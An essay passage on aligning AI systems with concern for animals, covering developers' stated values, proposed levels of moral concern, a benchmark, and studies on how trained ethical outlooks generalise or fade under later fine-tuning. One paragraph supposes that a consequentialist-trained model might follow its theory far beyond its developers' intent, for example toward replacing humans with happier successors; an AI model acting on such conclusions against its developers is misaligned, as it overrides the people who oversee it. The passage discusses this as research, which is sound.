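Anthropic also says in the constitution that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient and, if so, "what kind of weight its interests warrant" (quoted in The Decoder). If Claude has experiences such as satisfaction or discomfort, the company writes, "these experiences matter to us" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Fortune reports that this position sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic has a team working on the welfare of its models.

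OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The company's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, mentions no other species.

Animal Ethics argues that no way of aligning an AI is neutral between species, because someone always has to decide what counts as harm. If developers train a model to avoid racism and sexism but not to consider animals' suffering, they have in effect decided that it can ignore that suffering. They make the same decision if they build an AI that simply does what its users want, because animals aren't users.

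As Baum argued, developers can't avoid choosing how to weigh humans, animals and AIs, but this doesn't show which weights they should choose. Equal weight isn't neutral, since it can mean weighing individuals equally or weighing their interests equally.

Animal Ethics proposes three levels of concern. At the most demanding level, an AI would give comparable weight to the interests of all sentient beings. At the middle level, it would avoid causing serious suffering whenever doing so would barely hinder its other goals. At the lowest level, it would avoid trivialising animals' suffering in what it writes. HarvestBench comes close to testing the middle level, since the detours were only a small hindrance, and every model in the table failed it without the moral criterion.

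### What an animal-aligned AI would aim for

Even people who agree that an AI should help animals may want different things. Some care about how well each animal's life goes, some about leaving nature alone and some about keeping species in existence. These aims often agree on farmed animals but can conflict in the wild:

| Case | Individual welfare | Naturalness | Preservation of species |
|---|---|---|---|
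| Screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals | Let the flies die out | Leave them alone | Keep enough to breed |
| Deer starving in winter | Feed them and limit births | Leave them alone | Help only if the species is at risk |
| Altering animals' nerves to reduce pain | Do it if their lives improve | Don't do it | Depends on how much a species can change and remain the same one |

A broad principle such as compassion doesn't settle how an AI should weigh humans, animals and other AIs against each other. A precise rule might settle it, but could have unintended results. For example, weighting by number of synapses favours ants, as a group, over humans. Anthropic generally prefers "broad principles", which it expects to work better in new situations, and keeps fixed rules for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour.

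Developers could also train a model on many cases where most people would agree, such as paying slightly more for eggs from better-treated hens, and let it learn a general rule. But many rules fit these easy cases equally well, and they could lead to very different conclusions about harder ones, such as how to treat screwworms.

### Whether a rule carries over to new cases

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on four ethical outlooks. Three were based on consequences, universal duties and virtue, and the fourth was that the AI should serve humans and accept their authority. For each outlook, a larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests, and the small model learned from the rewritten answers.

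To see how far each outlook would spread, the researchers trained some versions on only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. These versions also became safer on other kinds, including some that the researchers had removed from the training examples. They also tended to agree with statements of the theory they were trained in. For example, the version trained narrowly in consequentialism agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with duty-based ones.

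A small model trained on a few hundred examples can learn something more general than the examples themselves. How well this works depends on the theory, and the theories that performed best after broad training did not always do so after narrow training. A developer who compared theories only on familiar cases could therefore pick the wrong one.

Most of the safety test involved requests that a model would refuse under any of the four outlooks, such as help with weapons or crime. The outlooks differ on questions like whether to replace humans with happier successors. A model that endorses consequentialism in a questionnaire may not conclude that humans should be replaced, or it may follow consequentialism much further than its developers expected.

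Later training can also weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained two copies of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to show concern for animals. They trained one on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion with good results, and the other on questions with compassionate answers. The first scored 77 per cent on ANIMA and the second 40 per cent, though the first had also been trained on far more text about compassion. They then trained both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48 and 42 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.
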